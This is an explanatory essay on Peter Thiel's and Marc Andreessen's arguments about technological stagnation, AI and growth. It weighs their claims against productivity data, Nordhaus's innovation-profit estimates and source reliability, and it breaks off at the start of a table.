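# Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen on technological progress and the value of humanity

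## Who Thiel and Andreessen are and what they have published

Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen are American venture capitalists, investors who buy shares in young companies hoping that a few will become very large. Both made their first fortunes on the early internet. They have written about technology and society for well over a decade, and both believe that nobody should slow technological progress, including progress in AI. Some critics say the two men put technology above the people it is supposed to serve. Thiel and Andreessen reject the charge and accuse their critics of the same thing.

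### The two men

According to The New Yorker, Thiel left his job at a law firm after seven months, traded derivatives for a while, wrote a book on campus politics with his friend David Sacks and started a hedge fund. In 1998 he put money into a startup run by the cryptographer Max Levchin, and less than a year later he was in charge of the company, which ran the money-transfer service PayPal. He hoped that a digital wallet might bring about "the erosion of the nation-state." He later co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, and the venture firm Founders Fund. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, adds that he was Facebook's first outside investor, backed Donald Trump early, and funded JD Vance's Senate campaign when Vance was a long shot. Vance, now vice president, calls Thiel "possibly the smartest person I'd ever met"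 in his 2026 memoir, which the National Catholic Reporter quotes, and credits him with a large part in his becoming Catholic. Thiel is a Protestant influenced by the French thinker René Girard, his mentor at Stanford. With Sam Wolfe, he has published two essays on the end of the world in the conservative religious journal First Things: *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025) and *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026). In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Reason quotes in *Wait, Wasn't Peter Thiel a Libertarian?*, called Thiel the conservative intellectual with the most influence on other conservative and libertarian intellectuals.

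Andreessen grew up in Wisconsin and studied computer science at the University of Illinois, where in 1993 he co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers. He then co-founded Netscape, whose Navigator browser brought the web to the general public. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (often written a16z), which has invested heavily in cryptocurrency and put $400 million into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X. He supported Democrats for years, but by 2024 he had switched to Trump after falling out with the Biden administration over cryptocurrency rules, antitrust and a proposed tax on billionaires. He publishes most of his essays on his firm's website, without an outside editor.

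### Two questions, and some vocabulary

Thiel and Andreessen both want technological progress to go on at full speed, and both say that humans are the ones who gain from it. People on every side of the dispute confuse the question of how fast progress should go with the question of whom it should benefit, but the two are separate. Someone can want AI slowed because it ought to serve people, and someone else can want it faster without minding much whether humans survive.

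People in the AI industry have recently begun to debate how fast the technology should advance. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for deliberately slowing the pace at which models gain new capabilities, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him. Thiel therefore disagrees with several of the people who build the technology he wants to protect. Pope Leo XIV is an equally prominent voice on the second question. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to safeguarding the human person in the age of AI.

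Several terms in this argument sound alike. Techno-optimism, the mildest, is the view that technology is the main source of human welfare and that people should advance it. Andreessen's version adds free markets and a strong dislike of regulation. Accelerationism goes further and holds that people should deliberately speed up technological and capitalist development. Accelerationists disagree about whether this serves humans, and the philosopher Nick Land, whom Andreessen names among his inspirations, holds views far from ordinary humanism. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and favours the fastest possible growth of technology and AI.

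The founders of e/acc, or effective accelerationism, took the word "effective" from effective altruism, a movement they oppose. Effective altruists try to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Many give to global health charities, but Thiel and Andreessen criticize those who work on existential risk from AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Much of Thiel's argument is about whether people should fear extinction or such a tyranny more.

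In this dispute, humanism means the view that human beings matter in themselves and that technology should serve them. This sense has little to do with Renaissance scholarship or atheism. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. A transhumanist can also be a humanist, since wanting people to live longer is consistent with valuing them. But if technology changes people enough, it becomes unclear whether the resulting beings are still the ones humanism was about, and some of the criticisms of Thiel and Andreessen start from that uncertainty.

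### The main texts

| Date | Text | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Thiel, *The Straussian Moment* | Violence and Western politics after September 11 | Signed essay |
| 2008 | Thiel, *The Optimistic Thought Experiment* | Investment under the shadow of catastrophe | Signed essay |
| 2009 | Thiel, *The Education of a Libertarian* | Technology as an escape from politics | Signed essay |
| August 2011 | Andreessen, *Why Software Is Eating the World* | The spread of software companies into other industries | Signed essay |
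| October 2011 | Thiel, *The End of the Future* | The slowdown of progress outside computing | Signed essay |
| 2014 | Thiel with Blake Masters, *Zero to One* | Startups and the making of new things | Book |
| 2015 | Thiel, *Against Edenism* | A Christian case for technology | Signed essay in First Things |
| April 2020 | Andreessen, *It's Time to Build* | America's failure to build, as the pandemic exposed it | Signed essay |
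| June 2023 | Andreessen, *Why AI Will Save the World* | The benefits of AI, and the motives of those who fear it | Signed essay |
| October 2023 | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | A creed of technology, markets and growth | Signed manifesto |
| July 2024 | Andreessen and Horowitz, *The Little Tech Agenda* | A political programme for startups | Signed essay |
| June 2025 | Thiel with Ross Douthat, New York Times | Stagnation, AI and the Antichrist | Edited interview |
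| September to October 2025 | Thiel, San Francisco lectures | The Antichrist | Closed; leaked recordings |
| November 2025 | Thiel and Wolfe, *Voyages to the End of the World*, First Things | Science and the Antichrist in fiction since Bacon | Signed essay |
| January 2026 | Thiel, Paris lecture | The Antichrist | Closed; press reports |
| March 2026 | Thiel, Rome lectures | The Antichrist | Closed; press reports |
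| July 2026 | Thiel and Wolfe, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, First Things | Benedict XVI's belief that the end was near | Signed essay |
| September to October 2026 | Thiel, Nashville lectures | The Antichrist, AI and its critics | Closed; leaked recordings and attendees' accounts |

As the last column shows, Andreessen published all his main texts under his own name. Thiel did the same until about 2015, but much of his commentary on AI and the Antichrist since then has been spoken, often with no press present. Critics can therefore quote Andreessen directly, but often have to do some work to establish what Thiel said.

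### How far to trust each kind of source

Signed essays and books deserve the most trust, because the author chose the words and stands behind them, and anybody can check a quotation. But Thiel's book and his two latest First Things essays have co-authors, so a particular phrase may not be his. Andreessen wrote the manifesto as a series of short declarations, with the words "We believe" more than a hundred times in some 5,200 words, and his earlier essays often explain his reasons better. Thiel also likes authors who hide things in their writing. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, he and Wolfe read decades of Benedict XVI's writings as a series of hints. They conclude that such reticence was an error, because nobody should be coy when the fate of the world is at stake, so Thiel may have given it up himself.

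The same essay shows why it helps to read the originals. Lichtenberg's summary in Fortune says that Thiel and Wolfe describe an Antichrist who "builds harmonized regulatory regimes" and uses existential risk to justify sweeping authority. The essay contains no such passage. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that frighten the young, and never mentions regulation. Thiel and Wolfe suspect that Benedict had in mind Hans Küng, a theologian who wanted a common ethic for the world's religions. Thiel has argued along the lines Lichtenberg describes, but in his lectures, which the article merges with the essay. Translation can also introduce errors. In the essay, Thiel says of his Rome talks that he "was not speaking publicly". In the machine-translated English version of Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), he says that he "had never spoken in public before", which is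 absurd because he has often spoken at conferences.

An interview with a published transcript comes next. The words are the speaker's, and a good interviewer gets answers that nobody would put in an essay, but editors cut material and people improvise when they speak. In a filmed conversation whose transcript the Hoover Institution has published, Thiel describes an old novel in which the Antichrist is a Jewish socialist senator from Vermont, and jokes that he was "a little bit nervous about Bernie Sanders". The remark would read as an accusation if it were quoted without the description of the novel.

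Public remarks are slightly weaker evidence when they are known only from a news report. Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, reports that Thiel accused Pope Leo of "inadvertently" serving as a Chinese communist agent by calling for AI regulation. The headline omits "inadvertently" and describes the pope as "working for the Chinese Communists". Whether Thiel thinks the pope is doing this knowingly or unknowingly considerably affects how to interpret the rest of his theory.

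It is usually clear who wrote a post on X and when, but less clear what views it commits the author to. People post to tease or to pick a fight, and they delete posts. In 2023 Andreessen put "e/acc" in his profile, which is solid evidence that he sided with the movement but almost no evidence about which of its doctrines he accepts. A post can show when someone sympathized with a movement or confirm a claim the author makes at length elsewhere, but an interpretation should not rest on a post alone.

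Thiel also gave a series of closed lectures in San Francisco to a sold-out audience, which was told to keep them off the record. The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) is based on recordings of the four talks, each about two hours long, and the magazine Arc notes that somebody anonymously gave tapes to the Guardian. Clarke (2025), in *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'*, quotes Thiel telling the audience that secrecy is "a pretty good marketing shtick" for anyone who wants to be heard. The tapes are therefore weak evidence of private beliefs that he keeps from the public, since he probably expected his remarks to get out.

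A newspaper's word-for-word quotation from a recording is good evidence that Thiel said the words, but weaker evidence of what he was arguing, since the reporter has picked a few sentences out of some eight hours. Reports made without a recording are less reliable still, as the coverage of Rome shows. Thiel's staff kept the press out, and Limbu (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings Antichrist lectures to Rome*, reports that even the guests learned the address only on the morning of the first talk. Fortune (2026) had to infer the content from the earlier lectures. The reports also disagree about the dates. IBTimes UK's *PayPal Co-Founder Peter Thiel Talks 'Antichrist' in Catholic Schools at Rome* says the series ran from 8 to 11 March. But on 13 March Winfield (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep*, was still announcing it as a Sunday-to-Wednesday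 event, which together with Limbu's starting date gives 15 to 18 March. Commentary further removed from the talks can get basic facts wrong. E-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026) says the San Francisco talks "went unrecorded", eight months after the Post had quoted from the recordings.

The evidence for Thiel's Nashville talks is mixed. Politico obtained recordings of the talks of 28 September and 5 October 2026, and Tuddenham quotes Thiel from Politico's report, so those quotations are second-hand but come from recordings. For the talks of 12 and 19 October, we have conflicting impressions from people who attended. VisuNews (2026), in *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*, found that Thiel had at last made his speculations about the Antichrist's identity concrete, though he seemed to be hedging. Motycka, in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, concluded after about six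 hours of lectures over four Mondays that Thiel never delivered what he had promised. Both writers are unsympathetic to Thiel, so bias does not explain the difference.

It is better to cite a claim from the lectures to a more reliable source where one exists. This is possible for much of their theology, because Thiel discussed it on the record before the tour. Conversations with Tyler (2024), which Cowen recorded with him before a Miami audience that February, covers the katechon, the figure in Christian theology who restrains the Antichrist, and has a full transcript. Much of what Thiel said in Nashville about Barack Obama and the pope exists only on a leaked tape. Such remarks can show what he was willing to tell a friendly audience that evening, but they are weak evidence of his settled view.

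## Thiel's claim that progress stalled around 1970

Most of what Thiel says about technology rests on the claim that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. He set out this stagnation thesis in *The End of the Future*, which National Review published on 3 October 2011 (The Stanford Review, *Is it the End of the Future?*).

Thiel generally argues that progress slowed around 1970, not that it stopped. In his June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, he said that change kept accelerating from about 1750 to 1970 and has since continued at a lower speed. He has always made an exception for computers, and usually says that people have innovated enormously in the world of bits and much less in the world of atoms, which covers energy, transport, medicine and most other things. He sometimes makes a stronger claim that is much easier to refute. In a 2012 debate with Eric Schmidt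 of Google, he spoke of "basically no progress on energy", according to Ngo and Nixon's collection of his statements.

This claim puts Thiel at odds with both Silicon Valley's enthusiasts and its doomsayers. He says both groups assume that everything is speeding up and disagree only about whether it will end in utopia or ruin.

### The evidence he gives

Thiel's favourite example is travel. It got faster for centuries, with ships, trains, cars and planes, and then in 2003 the airlines retired Concorde, the supersonic passenger jet. *Whither Hence?* (Pollack, 2011) quotes Thiel's passage on this at length, including his complaint about airport security. The example is a little unrepresentative, because very few people ever flew on Concorde. Ordinary jets have cruised at about the same speed since around 1960, so for most passengers travel stopped getting faster a decade before Thiel's date.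 Flying kept getting cheaper, though, which a measure of speed leaves out.

In 2011, Thiel pointed out that oil cost more, after inflation, than it had in the crisis of 1979–80. He thought that without dramatic breakthroughs in energy the world might fall back on coal. That forecast has held up poorly, since solar panels are now among the cheapest ways to add electricity and American power stations burn far less coal than they did in 2011.

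By Thiel's figures, grain yields rose 126 percent between 1950 and 1980 but only 47 percent in the three decades after that. Annual growth fell from about 2.8 percent to about 1.2 percent, but the later growth was on top of a much larger harvest. If yields stood at 100 in 1950, they reached 226 in 1980 and about 332 in 2011, so the average yearly gain fell only from 4.2 points to 3.4. Much of the argument about stagnation depends on whether steady additions count as progress or whether progress has to compound.

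The life expectancy of American men, which he also cites, rose by 4.7 years between 1970 and 1990 and by 3.8 years between 1990 and 2010, a mild slowdown.

Dementia is a better case for him. He told Douthat that researchers had made no progress on it in forty or fifty years because they were fixated on beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and he called the field a "stupid racket". The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026) applies the phrase to the whole biotech industry, though he said it only of dementia research. "No progress" is slightly too harsh. American regulators had by then approved three drugs that clear amyloid, though the maker of the first, aducanumab, had stopped selling it. In the main trial of the second, lecanemab, patients on the drug declined about 27 percent more slowly over eighteen months, but the difference was less than half a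 point on an 18-point scale, which many families would struggle to notice.

Other items are inaccurate. Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* lists Thiel's claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a third as many patents as it did twenty years earlier. The FDA approves drugs, not patents, and it approved 59 new drugs in 2018, a record at the time.

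Thiel acknowledges that nobody can add up progress in planes, crops and medicines, because, as he wrote in 2011, mastering even one field takes half a lifetime. He therefore used economic figures as an indirect test. If technology were improving quickly, people should be getting richer, so if they aren't, perhaps technology isn't improving quickly. He called the stagnation of real wages since 1973 the most important economic development of recent times, and concluded that progress in computers and failure in energy had roughly cancelled each other out. In the Schmidt debate he added that wages had risen sixfold between 1932 and 1972. But 1932 was close to the bottom of the Depression, so almost any comparison that starts there will make the following decades look better.

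He also asks whether people live better than their parents did. *The Fading American Dream* (Chetty, Grusky, Hell and colleagues, 2017) measured something close to this. It found that about 90 percent of Americans born in 1940 earned more at age 30 than their parents had at a similar age, compared with about half of those born in the early 1980s. This may be the best support for Thiel's sense of a broken promise. But the paper also estimates that sharing recent growth as evenly as in the earlier period would reverse more than 70 percent of the decline, while faster growth alone would reverse much less. Because incomes depend on how gains are shared as well as how large they are, they are a poor measure of technological progress.

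### His explanations

Thiel is more certain that progress slowed than he is about why. He told The Harvard Salient that such questions are "over-determined", meaning that any one of several causes would be enough. He contrasts a "nature" explanation, in which scientists made the easy discoveries first, with a "nurture" one, in which people became averse to risk and science became bureaucratic and regulated. He leans towards nurture, though his reasons are not really evidence for it. It is the more optimistic view, since people can reverse cultural changes, and he suspects that scientists who blame nature are excusing their own failures.

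Thiel says more about institutions. He argues that the wartime bomb project at Los Alamos worked because the government put a lot of money into what had been a free market of scientists, but that the bureaucracy that came with the money damaged science over the following decades. In the 1950s and 1960s, he says, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was "one person who knew 20 great people" and funded them. In his view, formal applications and peer review then drove out the eccentrics. He says that only about 2 percent of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, go to scientists under 40. He also blames regulators for reactors taking fifteen years to build instead of two.

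Some of Thiel's argument is nostalgia. In 2011 he wrote that a letter from Einstein would get lost in the White House mail room today. But the economist Alexander Sachs took Einstein's 1939 letter about the atomic bomb to Roosevelt in person, and even then the government did little for a long time.

Thiel thinks institutions are cautious because of fear, above all of nuclear weapons. He told the Hoover Institution that people took about a quarter of a century to react to the bomb. In his account, they realized around 1970 that they could blow up the world many times over, and asked what the point of more science was. He thinks the fear was partly reasonable, because so many useful technologies can also kill. He suggests that nobody threw a parade for the inventors of the mRNA vaccines because it would have reminded people of risky virus research in Wuhan. He still places himself in "the accelerationist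 camp". He explained the delay to The Harvard Salient by saying that culture begins in childhood, and that the baby boomers had grown up on Dr. Seuss instead of Tintin. It is hard to know what evidence could support or contradict this explanation.

Thiel's detailed example is nuclear power. He thinks the turn against reactors came in 1974, when India tested a bomb after receiving reactor technology from Canada and the United States, rather than with the accidents usually blamed, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. He says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official job is to make reactors safe, but its real one is to stop the spread of weapons. He is right that the accidents came too late to explain the turn, since American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s. But slowing electricity demand and expensive borrowing explain those cancellations without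 any hidden purpose. He is wrong that the commission has approved basically no reactor designs in almost fifty years. It has certified several, and two reactors of one such design, the AP1000, now run at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They opened about seven years late and cost far more than planned, which gives some support to his broader complaint about how hard it is to build.

He extends the same explanation to the counterculture. He told Douthat that Americans landed on the moon in July 1969, Woodstock began a few weeks later, and "with the benefit of hindsight, that's when progress stopped". In a 2022 interview with UnHerd, he described the stagnation as a slow victory for the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* argued that growth could not continue forever. He also worries that frightened people will accept a world government, but that argument does not depend on these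 dates.

### Why a slowdown would matter

Thiel treats slower progress as an emergency because he thinks Western institutions depend on growth. Credit is the simplest example. A lender hands over money because the borrower expects to earn more later, and if the growth doesn't come, the debt goes bad. In 2011 he used this to explain the financial crisis, arguing that investors bet on technology in the 1990s, lost, and then borrowed heavily against houses to get the returns that technology had failed to deliver. In 2026 he made the same point about budget deficits, student debt and the many PhDs who were counting on academic jobs.

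Thiel argues that politics also depends on growth, because a growing economy lets one group gain without another losing. In a zero-sum society, people get ahead only by taking from each other, and inheriting money may matter more than earning it. The Club of Rome had hoped that a world with less growth would be more equal, and Thiel points out that American inequality rose instead. Inequality did rise, but that doesn't show that slower growth caused it. The Harvard Salient's interviewer also raised the economist Joseph Schumpeter's opposite worry, that innovation itself breeds political revolt because the people it displaces organise against capitalism. Thiel conceded that technology is "not a panacea" and claimed only that many problems get worse without growth.

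### Definite optimism and the four futures

In *Zero to One* (2014), Thiel and Blake Masters describe the state of mind they think progress requires. They ask whether people expect the future to be better or worse, and whether people think anyone can know and shape it. People with a "definite" view make plans, while those with an "indefinite" view see the future as a matter of chance and keep their options open.

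| View | Expectation | What people do | Thiel's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite optimism | Better, if they plan and build it | Engineering, large projects | America until the 1950s and 1960s |
| Indefinite optimism | Better, in ways nobody can foresee | Finance and law | America from about 1982 |
| Definite pessimism | Worse, in ways they can foresee | Copying, saving, preparing | China |
| Indefinite pessimism | Worse, and beyond control | Waiting, and enjoying themselves | Europe |

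*Peter Thiel's CS183*, Masters's notes on the 2012 Stanford lecture behind the chapter, illustrates indefinite optimism with a chain of investment in which nobody has an idea for something to make. A founder sells his company and doesn't know what to do with the money, so he gives it to a bank. The bank doesn't know either and passes it to institutional investors, who spread it over a portfolio of shares. The companies try to generate spare cash, which goes back to the investors.

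The notes illustrate the older attitude with John Reber, an amateur theatre producer who proposed in the 1940s to dam San Francisco Bay and build a 32-lane highway. Congress held hearings on the plan. The new freshwater lakes would have evaporated too quickly, so the example supports holding hearings as much as making grand plans. Computing, which Thiel treats as an exception to the slowdown, is also awkward for his argument, because it kept advancing even though, as Pollack remarks, very few people foresaw what the personal computer or the internet would become. If indefinite optimism set in around 1982, it may help explain why the slowdown lasted, but it cannot have started one in 1970.

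The book's last chapter takes up four possible futures that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists in *The Future of Humanity* (2009): extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Shortform's summary of the chapter, *Technology and the Future*, calls the last one "takeoff", which leaves open whether the beings who take off are still human. Thiel rules out two of the four, leaving extinction or takeoff. He considers repeated collapse unlikely because people now have the knowledge to recover from anything short of total catastrophe. Most people expect a plateau, with poor countries catching up and the world then staying much as it is. But Thiel argues that without new technology to ease the strain, competition among billions more people for the same resources would turn into war, and a world war with modern weapons could end in extinction.

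Thiel's argument depends mostly on the claim that a technological plateau would lead to war, which he supports mainly with examples such as China, where doubling industrial output with today's methods would double the pollution. The claim is plausible if invention stops altogether but much less plausible if it merely slows, and the stagnation thesis asserts only a slowdown.

### What the productivity figures show

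Total factor productivity is a more direct measure of progress than wages. It is the part of economic growth not explained by growth in labour and capital, and it shows roughly how much better people have become at turning the same inputs into output. Robert Gordon (2016) estimated it for the United States in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*.

| Period | Annual growth of total factor productivity |
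|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

Productivity doubles in about 37 years at the first of these rates and in about 174 at the last. As a description, Thiel's stagnation thesis fits this record well. Growth slowed when he says it did, and its brief recovery coincided with the spread of the internet, which he counts as the one exception.

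One possible reply is that the statistics miss free services such as search engines and online maps. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2017) tested this for the years after 2004. He found that even generous estimates of these services' value to users fall well short of the roughly $3 trillion in annual output lost to the slowdown by 2015.

Gordon, though, explains the slowdown differently from Thiel. He thinks electricity, the combustion engine and indoor plumbing transformed life in a way that could happen only once. The Scholar's Stage's *Has Technological Progress Stalled?* likewise describes the inventions of the late nineteenth century as changes on the scale of the Neolithic Revolution within a single lifetime. On this view, we need to explain why progress was once so fast, not what went wrong in 1970. Pollack makes the related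 point that we should expect progress to surge after each major invention and then level off.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on this dispute. It defines research productivity as the growth rate that research yields divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. For the American economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every thirteen years.

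Thiel makes a cruder version of the same calculation. He says there are about a hundred times as many new PhDs as in the 1920s, so even if science is advancing as fast as it did then, the average scientist is 99 percent less productive. The inference is sound if the premise holds, but it shows only that progress takes more scientists than it used to, not that it has slowed.

For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips belong to computing, the field that Thiel exempts from the cultural decline. If research productivity fell steeply even there, in a lightly regulated industry full of ambitious people, then timid institutions can hardly be the main reason it fell elsewhere.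 I think this is the strongest evidence for the "nature" explanation that Thiel resists.

### Andreessen's change of mind

In April 2013 Thiel and Andreessen debated the claim at the Milken Institute Global Conference in California. Vator printed their opening statements. Thiel said that people used to mock inventions such as the aeroplane because they were strange and frightening, but now mock technology because it is trivial. He said that an iPhone has as much computing power as the Apollo missions, yet people use it to throw Angry Birds at pigs while riding a nineteenth-century subway. He called himself the optimist of the two because he thought people could do much better.

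Andreessen denied that there was a slowdown. He first addressed the slogan of Thiel's firm, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", whose second half refers to Twitter. He said that flying cars would waste energy and be dangerous, and that video calls already save people many journeys. Twitter, he argued, gave everyone "instant public global messaging for free", which earlier generations would have thought a miracle. He also argued that people nearly always dismiss great inventions at first, as they did the telephone, the car and the internet.

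That last argument proves less than it seems to, because people laughed at the car but also at plenty of things that deserved it and have since been forgotten. Thiel's forecasts were no better. He put Apple and Microsoft in or near a "computer rust belt" of companies that would stop innovating and whose profits would shrink, and each has since been worth more than $3 trillion. CNNMoney's *Peter Thiel* (2013) reports that he expected Twitter's employees to still have jobs in ten years and thought New York Times employees should worry about theirs. Within the decade, Elon Musk had bought Twitter and cut most of its staff.

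Seven years later Andreessen sounded much more like Thiel. He wrote *It's Time to Build* in April 2020, when American hospitals were short of masks, tests and ventilators. He asked why the country couldn't make them, and why it built so few new universities and so few homes in its richest cities. He also asked where the supersonic aircraft and high-speed trains were, "and yes, the flying cars". He thought America had the money and skill to build but lacked the will, and that established companies used regulation to keep newcomers out. Thiel told Douthat that Schmidt, Andreessen and Jeff Bezos, all of whom had once argued against him, had since "updated and adjusted" to varying degrees. *It's Time to Build* supports Thiel's claim about Andreessen, at least about the physical world.

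### Culture or political economy

Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, agrees that growth slowed but rejects Thiel's explanation. He thinks blaming Woodstock "doesn't even pass the laugh test" compared with the account of left-wing historians such as Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner, who described a "long downturn" from the early 1970s well before Thiel did. In Heer's version of their account, profits fell, and American elites responded by weakening labour, moving industry abroad and giving finance more power.

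Heer also points out that Richard Nixon won, not the hippies, and that after him came Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who deregulated and cut taxes on the rich. He argues that Thiel recommends much the same policies, which have had more than forty years to work and have failed.

Thiel can partly answer this because, although Reagan cut taxes and loosened the rules on finance, the rules Thiel mostly complains about, on drug trials, reactor licences and local building, stayed in place or grew stricter. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), otherwise critical of Thiel, accepts that regulation and the fear of lawsuits have held back some kinds of innovation, such as high-speed rail and nuclear plants. Heer's objection is stronger against the claim about the counterculture. Productivity growth also fell in Japan and much of Western Europe in the 1970s, and a music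 festival in New York State is unlikely to have caused that.

### Whether AI has ended the stagnation

In 2025, Thiel told Douthat he thought AI was about as big as the internet in the late 1990s, which he credited with adding perhaps one percentage point a year to economic growth for ten or fifteen years. He doubted that this would end the stagnation. Gordon's figures support his doubt. Adding a full point to the 0.40 percent of 2004–2014 gives 1.4 percent, still well below the 1.89 percent of the half-century before 1970.

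AI has advanced a great deal since that interview. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, that public models now reach up to 27 hours, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months. However, most of METR's tasks involve software, the one area where Thiel never denied rapid progress.

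The mathematical results are harder for Thiel to dismiss. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The same month, as Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), OpenAI released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. Thiel cites the formalization of quantum mechanics, along with penicillin, to show how productive the 1920s were. By that standard, theoretical discoveries count as progress, and 2026 was a very productive year.

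There has been little progress on his other tests. No airline flies passengers faster than Concorde did, and dementia has no cure. In his 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, Thiel spoke of an "AI revolution" but said that the productivity and income gains one would expect from abundant technology had not appeared. By the first official estimate, American output per hour in the third quarter of 2025 was 1.9 percent higher than a year earlier, close to the average annual growth since 1947. That figure predates the AI models of 2026, and new technologies have often taken years to affect productivity statistics. Factories, for example, had electric motors for decades before they rearranged their floors to make good use of them.

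AI may help settle the argument about what caused the slowdown. If progress slowed because ideas became harder to find, then AI that makes them easier to find should speed it up again, in medicine and energy as well as in mathematics. If Thiel is right that regulators and cautious institutions are the main obstacle, ideas will accumulate while trials delay new drugs and permitting delays new reactors.

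## Andreessen's economic case for unlimited growth

Thiel mostly asks why growth slowed. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, asks how far it could go, and answers that it never has to stop. Readers have to assemble the argument from his short declarations, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Everything good depends on growth. A society that stops growing starts fighting over what it already has, and in the end it collapses.
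2. Growth can come only from a larger population, greater use of natural resources, or better technology.
3. Developed countries are losing population, and resource use has "sharp limits, both real and political".
4. So only technology can keep growth going forever.
5. Free markets direct technology better than any planner could, because the people closest to the buyer know things that nobody at the centre knows. Markets also spread the gains widely and keep people in work.
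6. Intelligence (human and artificial) and energy feed each other, and people should "drive them both to infinity".
7. Prices then fall until physical goods are as cheap as pencils.
8. Such abundance can support a far larger population, 50 billion or more, and more people will have more ideas, which produce more abundance.

Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine, a phrase he credits to Nick Land.

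Most economists would accept something close to Andreessen's claim that only technology can sustain growth. He leaves out capital (machines, buildings and roads), but this hardly matters in the long run. In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before, so adding machines eventually stops making people richer unless the machines get better.

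A bigger difficulty is that technology may not be a separate source of growth, because somebody has to invent it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues, whose work on research productivity supports the "nature" explanation of the slowdown, found that steady growth takes more and more researchers. A simple way to write this is

growth rate of technology = θ × S ÷ A^β

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology already reached, θ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and S stays the same, technology keeps improving but its growth rate sinks towards zero. Steady growth requires S to keep rising. A shrinking population, which is one of Andreessen's reasons for relying on technology, would therefore eventually slow technology down as well.

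AI could resolve this problem in his argument, because if software can do research, S can rise while the population falls. In an interview with Lenny's Newsletter, he argued that AI is arriving at the perfect moment to counter demographic collapse and weak productivity. But his case for unlimited growth then depends on AI that can replace human researchers, even though his argument about jobs depends on people remaining worth hiring.

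### Who gets the gains

Andreessen argues that nearly all the economic value of a new technology goes to people other than its creators. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators capture about 2 percent of it, and concludes that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of Nordhaus's paper, he built a model of innovators' profits and estimated it for American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001, rather than following individual inventions. The larger the share of the gains from better technology that innovators keep, the more their profits should rise and the less buyers should benefit from lower prices. He counted only "Schumpeterian" profits, those above the normal return on investment and risk.

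Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture about 7 percent of the gain from an innovation in the first year. Their share then falls by about 20 percent a year as patents expire and competitors copy or improve on the product, while the public goes on benefiting. Over the life of an innovation, the innovator's share comes to about 2.2 percent. (Discounting future gains at 9 percent a year gives roughly this answer: 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 0.022.) *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction.

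Nordhaus thought this might help explain the dot-com bubble. If internet and computer companies could have kept 90 percent of the gains they created, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, which is close to how much their shares rose in value between 1995 and 2000. By his own estimates, it should have risen by only $400 billion.

Andreessen reports the number fairly, but "philanthropic" is the wrong word, because innovators try to keep the other 98 percent and competitors stop them. In *Zero to One*, Thiel advises founders to aim for a monopoly so that they can keep more of the value they create. The share innovators keep also varies a lot. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of the gains, while weather forecasters keep almost none. Nordhaus's data end in 2001, before Google and Facebook became large, so it is uncertain how well his average describes the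 companies that now sell AI.

His estimate also leaves out harm to people who neither buy nor sell the product, such as those who live downwind of a factory. If the total gain from an innovation is V and the outside harm is H, the innovator gets 0.022V and everybody else gets 0.978V − H.

| Outside harm, as a share of V | Everyone else's net gain for each $1 the innovator keeps |
|---|---|
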